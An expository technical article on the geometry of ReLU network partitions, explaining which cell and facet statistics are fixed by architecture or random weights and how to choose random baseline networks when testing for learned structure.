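# Telling learned structure from random structure in ReLU network partitions

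## What a ReLU partition is and why an untrained network has one

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units, or neurons, are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given network input, a neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. The on/off states of all the neurons divide the input space into flat-sided regions called cells, and this division is the network's partition. Within each cell, the network computes an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

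A network has a partition as soon as it has weights, and those weights usually start out random. Training changes the weights, and the partition changes with them. Before treating features of a trained network's partition as learned, we therefore need to know which ones random weights would also have produced.

### Boundaries, patterns and cells

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey by Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), gives the output of a ReLU neuron as max{0, w·h + b}, where h is the list of outputs from the previous layer, w is the neuron's list of weights and b is its bias. The neuron switches between off and on where w·h + b = 0, and the inputs that satisfy this equation form its boundary. For a first-layer neuron, h is the input itself, so the boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line if the input has two coordinates and a plane if it has three. The weights set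 the hyperplane's direction and the bias sets its position. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off, and a cell is a set of inputs that share one pattern.

A small network shows all of this. Take two inputs, x and y, and three first-layer neurons:

h₁ = max{0, −x}, h₂ = max{0, −y}, h₃ = max{0, x + y − 1}.

The three neurons' boundaries are the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1, which enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three neurons could produce eight on/off patterns, but only seven occur here, because all three would be on only if x and y were both negative and their sum were above 1. Each of the seven patterns has its own cell: the triangle, three cells along its sides and three that touch it only at a corner.

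We now add one second-layer neuron, h₄ = max{0, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1}. Its input depends on which first-layer neurons are on.

| Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Sum entering neuron 4 | Neuron 4's boundary in this cell |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off (the triangle) | −1 | none |
| on, off, off | −x − 1 | x = −1 |
| off, on, off | −y − 1 | y = −1 |
| off, off, on | x + y − 2 | x + y = 2 |
| on, on, off | −x − y − 1 | x + y = −1 |
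| on, off, on | y − 2 | y = 2 |
| off, on, on | x − 2 | x = 2 |

The six pieces join into a closed hexagon around the triangle, with corners at (−1, 0), (−1, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, −1) and (0, −1). Every corner lies on one of the three first-layer lines, because a term in neuron 4's sum switches on or off there. The hexagon cuts six of the seven cells in two, making 13 cells in all. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) uses an arrangement of the same form as its running example.

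Such a boundary is usually called a bent hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that for almost all weights a later neuron's boundary is flat inside each cell of the earlier layers, so it can bend only where it meets an earlier boundary. The boundary need not be one connected sheet, and it can cross itself. "Almost all" excludes cases such as neuron 4 having a bias of 0 instead of −1. Its sum would then equal zero throughout the triangle, and its "boundary" would be a filled shape. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) works through a two-layer case of this kind. Biases drawn at random from a continuous range produce such cases with probability zero.

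### One affine map per cell

Let the output of the small network be h₄ itself. At the input (3, 1) only neuron 3 is on in the first layer, with value 3, so neuron 4 outputs 2. Every other input with the same pattern goes through the same arithmetic, and the output there is x + y − 2. In a network with two hidden layers the general expression is

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where x now stands for the whole input vector, the W's are weight matrices, the b's are bias vectors, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The D's are constant within a cell, so the whole expression collapses to Ax + c, with A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. For the same reason each neuron's state amounts to one linear inequality on the input. A cell is what satisfies all of these inequalities at once, which makes it a convex polytope, possibly one that runs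 off to infinity.

Crossing a facet, a flat side that two cells share, switches exactly one neuron on or off. For example, moving out of the cell where the output is x + y − 2 by crossing the line x = 0 above y = 2 changes the output to y − 2. The difference, −x, is what neuron 1 contributes once it is on, and the rest of the computation stays the same.

A network can also compute the same function in two neighbouring cells. Inside the hexagon, neuron 4 is off and the output is zero in all seven cells, so the 13 cells yield only seven distinct pieces of output. This happens because a layer of one neuron can easily switch off entirely. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, calculate that a layer of n neurons with random weights is entirely off at a given input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in 10¹⁹ for 64 neurons.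 They also compared the number of neuron switches with the number of kinks in the output along straight segments through the input space. The two agreed in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements, and the six exceptions came from numerical tolerance. Treating cells and linear regions (the pieces on which the output is a single affine function) as the same thing does little harm for networks of ordinary width.

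### Why interpretability researchers look at partitions

Most interpretability methods only approximate what a trained network computes and how. The partition allows an exact description, because within each cell a single affine map fully describes how the output depends on the input. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) relies on this fact. It groups inputs that share an activation configuration and proves that each group fills one convex polytope. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks store meaning in groups of nearby cells. Gaines and Bi list other uses of the partition, including robustness analysis, error prediction and the detection of toxic text in language models.

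*on polytopes*, a LessWrong post, is more skeptical and describes the individual cells as "to leading order, a geometric form of noise". It compares them to the line segments made by choosing random points on a sine curve and joining them. The length of each segment mostly reflects the random choice of points, although averages over many segments would give some information about the curve. If this is right, single cells are poor evidence about learning, but bulk statistics may be good evidence. Measurement is needed to find out which statistics are informative.

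### Why random weights give an orderly partition

The construction above does not depend on training. In a network with random weights, the neurons' boundaries are as sharp as in a trained one, boundaries from later layers bend where they cross those from earlier layers, and the cells are convex and fit together without gaps.

An untrained network's partition also resembles learned organisation in other ways. A short step through input space crosses few boundaries, so nearby inputs tend to share most of their activation pattern whatever the weights are. Neighbouring cells differ in the state of one neuron, so they tend to compute similar functions. Black and colleagues expected nearby cells to have similar meanings for this second reason, assuming that no neuron has unusually large weights. But their argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally well to an untrained network.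 Sorting inputs by activation pattern in such a network should therefore group similar inputs together.

Random networks are also regular in how many boundaries they have. Along a line through input space, each neuron adds a roughly constant number of pieces, whichever layer it is in. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) explains why. With ordinary starting weights, a neuron's weighted sum changes at a moderate rate along the line, so over a limited distance it cannot cross its whole range many times. It therefore crosses a randomly placed threshold only a few times. Some weights do make each new layer multiply the number of pieces, and a known construction uses only 3n + 4 neurons to produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. But the paper also shows that adding a little random noise to that network's weights and biases destroys most of the teeth.

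Training does not seem to change the number of cells much. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to classify handwritten digits and counted the cells on planes through the input space. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons, about what is expected for random weights, and changed little over 20 passes through the training data. The total number of cells is therefore weak evidence of learning, though the boundaries could have moved without changing the total.

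### Five sources of structure

A feature of a trained network's partition can come from any of five places.

Geometry gives a partition some features with practically any weights. Three lines make seven cells if no two are parallel and they do not all meet at one point. Gaines and Bi proved that in a network with d inputs the cells have at most 2d neighbours on average, regardless of width or depth. The 13 cells of the worked example share 21 sides, an average of about 3.2 neighbours against a limit of 4. In the same example, where neuron 1 is the only first-layer neuron on, neuron 4's boundary is x = −1, parallel to neuron 1's own boundary at x = 0. Any boundary neuron 4 has in that cell must be parallel to neuron 1's, however deliberate it looks, because neuron 4's sum there is a multiple of neuron 1's sum plus a constant.

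Other features, such as the roughly constant number of pieces per neuron, are typical of random weights but not inevitable. A network with all its weights and biases at zero has a single linear region, but no ordinary random draw produces such a network.

Architecture and data can produce a pattern without learning, and this is perhaps the easiest of the five to mistake for learning. Özkan and Hirsch used medical records of 569 breast masses, each with 30 measurements and a label of malignant or benign. They joined pairs of held-out records with straight segments and counted the neuron switches along each segment (the switch count) in networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Before training, segments between two malignant cases crossed 46.5 switches on average, while segments from a malignant to a benign case crossed 70.6. The difference came from the positions of the points, since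 a formula that uses no labels, only the positions of the endpoints, the layer widths and the variances of the random weights, gave 47.1 and 71.0. In a trained network, the same figures would look like boundaries gathering between the classes.

A trained network also keeps something of its own starting weights, which is different from resembling random networks on average. A boundary that training hardly moved stays near where the starting weights put it. A fresh random network has its boundaries elsewhere, so comparing the trained network with fresh ones can make an inherited boundary look learned. Özkan and Hirsch's three-layer networks provide weak evidence of such inheritance. Along segments between random points unrelated to the data, the first layer's switch count changed by 0.0 ± 0.6% during training, but boundaries can move without changing how many of them a segment crosses.

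In the two-layer networks, training lowered the switch count by 24.1% between malignant cases and by 22.5% between benign ones, and raised it by 18.6% between the classes. Along the segments unrelated to the data, the count fell by only 4.3%. Each of the three changes on data segments went in the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. A uniform thinning or thickening of boundaries would have changed all the counts in the same direction, so this is good evidence of learned structure, though from a single dataset.

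### A statistic, a random counterpart, a measured difference

A test for learned structure compares a statistic, which is a number computed from the partition by a fixed rule, with the same statistic computed for a random network or arrangement, called the random counterpart. Özkan and Hirsch used the switch count as the statistic and the same network before training as the counterpart, with the formula as a check. The differences they measured are the percentages above. The choice of counterpart determines which explanations the test can rule out. Fresh random networks of the same shape, measured at the same data points, account for geometry, random averages, and the contribution of architecture and data. Only a comparison with the network's own starting weights can show what it inherited from them.

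Scoring better than chance is weak evidence of learned structure, because a randomly initialised network may do so too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, reports a similar result for BERT, a language model. Simple classifiers trained on BERT's internal activations predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative far better than chance at every layer. But when they were compared with the same classifiers trained on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, the advantage was not statistically significant at any layer. The paper calculates a p-value by adding one to the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, then dividing by one plus the total number of random networks. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value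 is about 0.048, so a strong claim needs more of them.

The counterpart also has to be a network, or something with a network's regularities. *PhysSAE* (2026) looked for known physical quantities in the activations of networks trained to solve physical equations, and considered a baseline that shuffled each quantity's values across the input grid. Shuffling destroys smoothness, but an untrained network already computes many smooth functions of its input. Every smooth quantity therefore beat the shuffled baseline easily, and beating it gave no information about what training had done.

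## Statistics that no choice of weights can change

Some statistics of a partition have the same value in every network of a given shape, whether trained or random. Comparing them cannot reveal learning, so the first step in any test is to exclude them. The clearest cases come from networks with one hidden layer, because mathematicians had already worked out the exact counts for flat hyperplanes.

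### The number of cells in a one-layer network

With d inputs and n hidden neurons, the partition is an arrangement of n hyperplanes in d-dimensional space. For almost all weights and biases the hyperplanes are in general position. *On the Enumeration of a Certain Type of Hyperplane Arrangements* (2020) gives the two conditions: any r hyperplanes, for r up to d, meet in a flat set of dimension d − r, and no point lies on more than d of them. The number of cells is then

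R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of n. Papers on neural networks usually credit this formula to Buck (1943) or Zaslavsky (1975), though *Binary binomial equivalence via hyperplane arrangements* (2026) traces it back to Steiner and Schläfli.

The formula follows from adding the hyperplanes one at a time. The first n − 1 hyperplanes cut the new one into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing cell in two. So R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1), and repeating the step gives the sum above. The calculation does not use the positions or tilts of the hyperplanes. *Shattering-Extremal Systems* (2012) reaches the same total in another way, with as many cells as there are sets of at most d hyperplanes, including the empty set. For three lines in a plane, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 cells.

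Eight neurons and four inputs give 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163 cells. Eight neurons have 256 possible on/off patterns, so 93 patterns never occur. The weights determine which patterns are missing, but not how many.

Setting every bias to zero breaks general position, because all the hyperplanes then pass through the origin. The cells become cones, and their number falls to 2R(n − 1, d − 1). A copy of one neuron's hyperplane, shifted off the origin to one side, meets every cell on that side exactly once. The other n − 1 hyperplanes cut this copy into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, so there are that many cells on each side of the original hyperplane. For eight neurons and four inputs, the total is 2 × 64 = 128.

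Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, prove an equivalent formula and point out that networks often start training with all their biases at zero. Training would take such a network from 128 cells to 163 by moving its biases, whatever the task, and so would adding random noise to them. With zero biases, every cell is an unbounded cone. The increase equals the number of bounded cells in an arrangement in general position, which is C(n − 1, d), here 35.

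The number of cells in a one-hidden-layer network does change if the weights satisfy some exact relation. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018) show in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that if the first-layer weight matrix has rank r, so that its rows span only r dimensions, the sum of binomial coefficients that gives the count stops at C(n, r). A matrix that is only close to low rank still has the full count, because the crossings that exact low rank would remove still exist, but far away. Apart from such exact cases, the count gives no information about learning.

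### Counts inside a window

The number of cells that meet a bounded region, such as a box around the data, does depend on the weights. For a convex region, it equals the number of sets of at most d hyperplanes that have a common point inside the region, again including the empty set. In the earlier example with three lines, a small disc around the origin contains the crossing of two lines and misses the third, so it meets four of the seven cells. A small disc in the middle of the triangle meets only one cell because no line passes through it.

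For eight neurons and four inputs, the number of regions in a window can be anywhere from 1 to 163, depending on where training puts the boundaries and their crossings. A change in this number doesn't necessarily reflect learned structure. For example, multiplying all the biases by ten moves every boundary away from the origin and leaves a window there with no boundaries, so the random network used for comparison has to match the trained network's scale.

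Taking a two-dimensional slice makes the partition easier to draw, but the cell count still doesn't depend on the weights unless the slice is limited to a bounded window. Almost any whole plane through the input space of the same network meets the eight boundaries in eight lines in general position, which always make 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 cells.

### The average number of facets

The average number of facets per cell looks like a measure of shape, and one might expect it to depend on what the network has learned. In one hidden layer it is fixed too. The other n − 1 hyperplanes cut each hyperplane into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece is a facet shared by two cells. The average is therefore

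2n · R(n − 1, d − 1) / R(n, d).

Eight neurons with four inputs produce 8 × 64 = 512 facets and 163 cells. Each facet borders two cells, so the average cell has 2 × 512 / 163 = 6.28 facets. As the number of neurons n grows, this average rises towards 2d, where d is the number of inputs, so the limit here is 8. The face-counting formula that *Convex cones, integral zonotopes, limit shape* (2016) credits to Buck and Zaslavsky covers faces of every dimension in the same way. With all biases at zero, there are 352 facets and 128 cells, so the average is 5.5 and its limit is 2(d − 1).

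Gaines and Bi unintentionally demonstrate this well. They trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points, using new data for each experiment, and then enumerated all the cells. Their one-layer results appear here beside the formulas.

| Inputs | Neurons | Cells, formula | Cells, enumerated | Average facets, formula | Average facets, enumerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 37 | 37.00 ± 0.00 | 3.46 | 3.46 ± 0.00 |
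| 3 | 8 | 93 | 93.00 ± 0.00 | 4.99 | 4.99 ± 0.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 163 | 163.00 ± 0.00 | 6.28 | 6.28 ± 0.00 |
| 5 | 8 | 219 | 219.00 ± 0.00 | 7.23 | 7.23 ± 0.00 |
| 3 | 16 | 697 | 696.80 ± 0.45 | 5.56 | 5.55 ± 0.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,517.00 ± 0.00 | 7.32 | 7.32 ± 0.00 |
| 5 | 16 | 6,885 | 6,884.87 ± 0.35 | 9.02 | 9.02 ± 0.00 |

The number of cells has zero spread because a formula fixes it, though someone who didn't know the formula might mistake this for a stable result of training. Gaines and Bi cite Buck for the constant number. The share of bounded cells is also fixed, and they report it as 0.21 for eight neurons and four inputs, which is 35/163. The sizes of the cells can vary, and in the same networks the average volume of a bounded cell was 4.78 ± 9.59.

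Forced values are still useful for checking software. A network with 16 neurons and five inputs must have 6,885 cells, so an average of 6,884.87 means the enumeration missed a cell in some networks. Five networks would give the figure of 696.80 ± 0.45 if the program missed one cell in one of them. The program finds neighbouring cells by solving linear optimisation problems with a small numerical tolerance, so it could easily miss a very thin cell.

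The same check shows a larger error in another column. Gaines and Bi estimate the diameter of each partition, which is the number of facets one must cross to travel between the two cells furthest apart. In a one-layer network, a straight path crosses each hyperplane at most once, and the two ends of a long enough line lie on opposite sides of all of them, so the diameter is exactly n, the number of neurons. For eight neurons and four inputs, the estimate is 10.60 ± 0.42 instead of 8. Gaines and Bi took the midpoint between an upper and a lower bound, which is too high in these networks. The spread of 0.42 comes entirely from the estimation method, although in a table it looks like a difference between networks.

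### Facets in deeper networks

Gaines and Bi extend the limit of 2d to deeper networks, for almost all weights. Their proof removes one last-layer boundary at a time and counts the cells and facets lost. Suppose the boundary consists of p flat pieces that meet each other along q ridges. Removing each piece merges the two cells it separated, so the partition loses p cells. It also loses p + q facets, because the p pieces were themselves facets and, at each ridge, two facets of another boundary merge into one.

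The hexagon from the earlier example has six pieces and six corners. Removing it reduces the partition from 13 cells and 21 sides to 7 cells and 9 sides.

If cells have at most 2d facets on average, there are at most d times as many facets as cells, because two cells share each facet. If this bound holds before a boundary is added, it still holds afterwards provided that q is at most (d − 1)p. This condition is always met with one hidden layer, because the new boundary is a flat hyperplane that the existing hyperplanes divide into an arrangement in d − 1 dimensions, and the theorem for that dimension gives the inequality. It is also always met with two inputs at any depth, because the pieces of the boundary are then segments or rays with at most two ends, and two pieces share each corner.

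For deeper networks with three or more inputs, the proof treats a bent boundary as if it were the partition of a ReLU network with one input fewer, but this step can fail. For example, with three inputs, the planes of 15 first-layer neurons can form three stacks of five nearly parallel planes, which cross to make a 6 × 6 × 6 grid. A second-layer neuron can combine these neurons so that its weighted sum alternately rises and falls along each direction of the grid. Its boundary is then a surface full of tunnels, with 216 pieces and 540 ridges, or 2.5 ridges per piece, which exceeds the proof's limit of 2.

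The first layer alone has 576 cells and 1,590 facets. Adding two such second-layer neurons with slightly different biases raises the totals to 1,008 cells and 3,102 facets, an average of 6.15 facets per cell, which is above the supposed limit of 6. Small changes to the weights do not change these counts, so the condition "almost all weights" does not exclude the example.

An average of 2d or more neighbours per cell, where d is the number of inputs, takes deliberate design, and every network that Gaines and Bi enumerated has an average below 2d. With four inputs and layers of 16 neurons, the average was 7.32 for one hidden layer, 7.72 for two, 7.82 for three and 7.85 for four. They also prove that each cell has at least d neighbours if the first layer has at least d neurons, so these averages must lie between 4 and 8. One should therefore expect an average close to 2d from any fairly large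 network, trained or not.

In networks with two or more layers, the counts vary from one network to another. Networks with four inputs and two layers of eight neurons had 2,245 ± 630 cells and an average of 7.25 ± 0.18 facets per cell. Learning might account for part of that variation, but the table includes no untrained networks for comparison.

### Worst-case bounds on the number of cells

Much of the theory of deep ReLU networks concerns the largest number of cells an architecture can produce. The simplest upper bound is 2 to the power of the number of neurons, one cell for each possible activation pattern. Montúfar (2017) tightened this by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the bounds. Inside each cell of the earlier layers, the n neurons of the next layer act as n hyperplanes, which cut the cell into at most R(n, d) pieces if no layer is narrower than d. For L layers of width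 n, the bound is R(n, d) to the power L.

A network reaches this bound only if every neuron's boundary passes through every cell of the earlier layers and the boundaries make all the possible crossings inside each cell. Serra and colleagues show that this is sometimes impossible. Neurons that are off output zero, so a cell where few neurons are on gives the next layer fewer dimensions to cut. In the earlier example, neuron 4 could not cut the triangle because all three first-layer neurons were off there. For four inputs and two layers of four neurons, accounting for this lowers the bound from 256 cells to 163, while the trained networks of that shape averaged 73.

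Montúfar and colleagues also constructed weights in 2014 that produce exponentially many cells. The table applies these results to networks with four inputs and 16 neurons per layer. It also includes the number of cells for a single layer with the same total number of neurons.

| Hidden layers | Trained networks, enumerated | One layer with as many neurons | Some weights reach at least | No weights exceed |
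|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 ± 8,608 | 41,449 | 644,352 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 223,000 ± 72,000 | 213,053 | 165 million | 16 billion |
| 4 | 624,000 ± 96,000 | 679,121 | 42 billion | 40 trillion |

The trained four-layer networks have about one cell for every 64 million that the upper bound allows. The most extreme possible weights set that bound, and ordinary weights of any kind fall far below it, so the gap doesn't show that training found an unusually simple solution. The trained counts are within about 10% of what the same neurons would give in a single layer. Random weights should also give counts of about that size, because they produce a roughly constant number of pieces per neuron.

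A large number of regions would not show that a network learned its structure either, because the number can come from a restriction on the weights. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine agree that random weights are very unlikely to produce exponentially many regions. They therefore restrict the weights so that a network of depth k has exactly 2ᵏ regions before training and keeps them throughout training.

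The number of regions also depends on how the neurons are divided among layers. Serra and colleagues counted the regions exactly in networks trained on handwritten digits. Each network had 22 neurons split between two hidden layers, and they trained ten networks for each split. The counts varied with the split in much the same way as the upper bound, which falls when an early layer is narrow. The bound depends only on the architecture, so a difference in region counts between two trained networks of different shapes may have nothing to do with what they learned.

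### What "surprisingly simple" means

Fan and colleagues studied the shape of cells rather than their number. They call a cell simple if it has fewer than half as many facets as the network has neurons. The cells they found were simple under four common random initialization methods, in networks of several widths and depths. In one set of experiments, they used networks with three inputs and hidden layers of 80 and 40 neurons, and found cells by sampling 8,000 points in a cube. A cell in such a network could have up to 120 facets, but the ones they found had far fewer.

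Low facet counts are surprising only in comparison with the number of neurons. For almost all weights, a single layer of 120 neurons with three inputs has an average of 5.95 facets per cell. With that average, at least 90% of the cells must have fewer than 60 facets and so count as simple, whatever the network has learned. This calculation does not apply exactly to the two-layer network, but twice the input dimension, 2d = 6, is a much better guide to the facet counts of its cells than 120.

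The 2d figure also changes how to interpret their largest experiment. In a modified LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network trained on handwritten digits, they estimated the number of facets of the cells around 200 random images. The average was 1,677 out of a possible 26,796, or about 6%. But the network has 784 inputs, so 2d is 1,568, only slightly below that average. Choosing cells through random points favours large ones, which probably raises the average.

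Fan and colleagues do not attribute the simplicity to training. They call it an implicit bias, a term that usually refers to a preference for simple solutions in the training method, but they explicitly widen the term to include constraints from the geometry of the network itself. Their theorems also come with stated conditions:

- For one hidden layer in general position, the average is at most 2d plus a term that shrinks as the layer widens.
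- For networks of any depth with two inputs and wide layers, it is at most 4.
- For networks of any depth with zero biases, it is at most 3d − 2 plus a shrinking term.

All three assume a large box around the input space, and the first and third count the walls of the box as facets. In the zero-bias case, the walls contribute d of the 3d − 2, which leaves the 2(d − 1) found above. The proof for that case treats every boundary as a hyperplane through the origin, so it is convincing for the first layer but less convincing for later layers, whose boundaries bend.

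They also construct a partition with complicated cells. All the first-layer hyperplanes meet at one point to form a many-sided cone, and second-layer neurons slice the cone repeatedly. The average number of facets per cell approaches the number of first-layer neurons, but only as some weights go to infinity. With finite weights, the slices continue into neighbouring cells.

Two further theorems concern trained networks. If the first-layer weight matrix has rank r, the one-layer limit drops from 2d to 2r. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that training tends to produce low-rank matrices. Training would then lower the average, but only if the rank is exactly low. A random matrix of the same rank would have the same limit, so the facets give no information beyond the rank.

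Fan and colleagues also followed two networks through training. For one that classified handwritten digits, they drew the cells on a plane through one of the images. The number of cells grew, but almost all of them were still triangles or quadrilaterals. A plane slice is the partition of a network with two inputs, where cells have at most four sides on average, so we would expect these shapes with or without training.

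The other network had five inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and predicted whether COVID-19 patients were at high risk. The number of cells within a bounded box fell during training. Cells with fewer than eight facets became rarer and cells with 10 to 13 became more common, while none had more than 22. The theorems don't fix the distribution of facet counts, so this change could reflect learning. But if the biases started at or near zero, some of the shift may have come from their moving away from zero, since with five inputs the one-layer limit is 8 for zero biases and 10 otherwise. Giving the untrained network random biases as large as the trained ones would show how much of the shift remains.

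## Choosing a random network to compare against

Random networks used for comparison differ in how much of the trained network they keep, and a comparison tests only what the random network changes. For example, if the random network keeps the size of the weights but redraws their directions, a difference between the two networks' partitions is evidence about the effect of the learned directions.

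*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) applies this rule to networks wired like maps of brain connections. One popular way of randomizing such networks also puts heavy weights on the links between the best-connected nodes. After the usual rescaling, this weakens the signals passing through the network and lowers performance, for reasons unrelated to the wiring. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a brain-wired network seemed to learn faster at first than a random one. The difference fell to nearly zero once both networks started from the same kind of random weights and the random network kept each node's number of connections.

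### The candidates

The crudest random model to compare against is a set of independent random hyperplanes, one for each neuron, with directions and distances from the origin drawn from a chosen distribution. It is easy to calculate with and reasonable for one hidden layer. However, even an untrained deep network differs from it, because the boundaries of neurons in later layers can bend.

A fresh initialization has the same architecture as the trained network, with new starting weights drawn in the same way. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, treats untrained networks as a matched reference for what training adds beyond the architecture. But training usually changes the size of the weights, and a difference between the trained network and a fresh one may reflect only that change.

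The network's starting checkpoint is the network before its first training step. It is essential when someone has designed the starting weights, as Milkert and colleagues did, because only the checkpoint shows how many regions existed before training. One checkpoint gives a single before-and-after change, so researchers need to repeat the comparison from many sets of starting weights.

A moment-matched network has the same architecture as the trained network, but the entries of each weight matrix are drawn from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. For partitions, the biases need to be redrawn in the same way. The resulting network matches the overall size of the trained weights but loses any low-rank structure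 and any differences in weight size between neurons.

Shuffling the trained weights preserves more of the network's structure. If we permute the weights within each first-layer neuron and leave its bias alone, each neuron's boundary changes direction but stays at the same distance from the origin. We can also keep a matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs along different directions, and randomize the directions. Randomly rotating the inputs about their mean preserves even more, because the whole partition turns rigidly relative to the data and every cell keeps its shape, volume and neighbours.

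Finally, we can train a second network with the same procedure and inputs but shuffled labels, so there is no real relation between inputs and labels to learn. Random labels are harder to fit, so after equal training the two networks will usually differ in training error. Matching the error instead means training them for different lengths of time, so it's worth reporting both comparisons.

| Counterpart | What it keeps | What a difference shows | What it leaves open |
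|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random hyperplanes | Numbers of inputs and neurons | The boundaries do not behave like independent flat planes with the assumed spread | Whether depth, weight size or training is responsible |
| Fresh initialization | Architecture and starting recipe | The trained network is unlike typical untrained ones | Whether weight size explains it, and what the network inherited from its own start |
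| Own starting checkpoint | The exact starting weights as well | Training changed the statistic in this network | Whether the change depends on the task or only on weight size |
| Moment-matched network | Architecture, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix | The overall size of the weights does not explain the statistic | Whether low rank, uneven neurons or particular directions explain it |
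| Weights shuffled within each neuron | Each neuron's bias and set of weights | It matters which weight goes with which input | Whether the labels or only the inputs shaped that assignment |
| Matched singular values | How strongly each layer stretches its inputs | The directions of stretching matter | The same, and whether changes in individual neurons' weight sizes contribute |
| Rotated inputs | The shape of the whole partition | The partition's orientation relative to the data matters | Whether the labels or only the inputs determined that orientation |
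| Shuffled labels | Inputs, architecture and training procedure | The real labels matter | Whether they matter through what they teach or because they are easier to fit |

These networks are listed only roughly from least to most strict, because a moment-matched network keeps the size of the trained weights and a starting checkpoint does not. A study can use several of them. If a statistic differs from a fresh initialization but not from a moment-matched network, the size of the weights is enough to explain the difference.

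*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds partly trained checkpoints and networks in which only one block of layers is random. These can help to show when in training, or at which layers, a structure arises. *PhysSAE* compared each trained network with five untrained ones and with 15 or 18 networks trained on other equations. For each statistic, the trained network had to exceed the 95th percentile of these comparison networks. Including networks trained on other tasks helps to separate the effects of the task from those of training in general.

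Any random counterpart should be drawn several times. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, a single random placement of the weights could shift a result by about one standard deviation of the random networks' scores, which was enough to reverse the sign of the wiring effect for some subjects.

### Matching biases and weights

A first-layer boundary w·x + b = 0 lies at distance |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With weights (3, 4) and bias −10, that distance is 2. Doubling both the weights and the bias leaves the boundary where it was, while doubling only the weights moves it to distance 1. The first-layer boundaries of two networks therefore match in scale only if the ratio of bias to weight length matches.

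The usual random biases can be so small relative to the data that the network is almost a zero-bias network, in which every first-layer boundary passes through the origin. By default, PyTorch draws both the weights and the biases of a fully connected layer uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the weight vectors have length about 0.58 and no bias exceeds 0.036 in magnitude, so practically every boundary lies within about 0.06 of the origin. A typical digit, with pixel values between 0 and 1, is about 9 from the origin. Bounded cells can therefore appear among the data simply because training enlarges the biases.

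In later layers, the size of the incoming signals also affects the partition. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) multiplied all the starting parameters of some networks by eight to induce grokking, in which performance on new data improves long after the network has fitted its training data. This scaling doesn't move the first-layer boundaries, but it makes the second layer's inputs eight times as large, so that layer's biases have an eighth of their former influence, and the third layer's biases have a sixty-fourth. A fresh network without the factor of eight therefore has a different partition from the scaled network even before training.

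Rescaling the inputs has a similar effect. Multiplying every input by 255, as when pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, is equivalent to dividing the first-layer biases by 255. Subtracting the average image moves the centre of the data to the origin, and a random network with small biases has all its first-layer boundaries near the origin. Preprocessing alone can therefore crowd a random network's boundaries around the centre of the data. The trained and random networks need identical preprocessing, and any fixed measuring radius has to suit it, because the same radius covers relatively less of the input space when the images are on a larger scale. Humayun and colleagues counted boundaries within a radius of 0.005 around images for one network and 0.0001 for another.

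### Dead neurons and shared weights

A dead neuron is off for every input in the data. Its boundary may still exist but separates no data points, so a trained network with many dead neurons behaves near the data like a narrower network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) audits a trained network with 1,024 hidden neurons. On 2,000 held-out inputs, 3.6% of the neurons were dead, and the average neuron was on for 27% of inputs. Neurons with symmetric random weights and biases would be on for half the inputs on average.

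Cells depend on combinations of boundaries, so losing 3.6% of the neurons can remove a much larger share of the cells. In a plane, removing 3.6% of the lines removes about 7% of the crossings. In a wide single-layer network with ten inputs, losing that share of the neurons can remove about 30% of the cells. A researcher could mistake this loss for a simplification of the boundaries that remain. To avoid this, the researcher can remove the same share of neurons from the random network, or set each random neuron's bias so that the neuron is on for the same share of the data as a trained neuron. Neuron death is an effect of training, though, so the unmatched comparison is still worth reporting.

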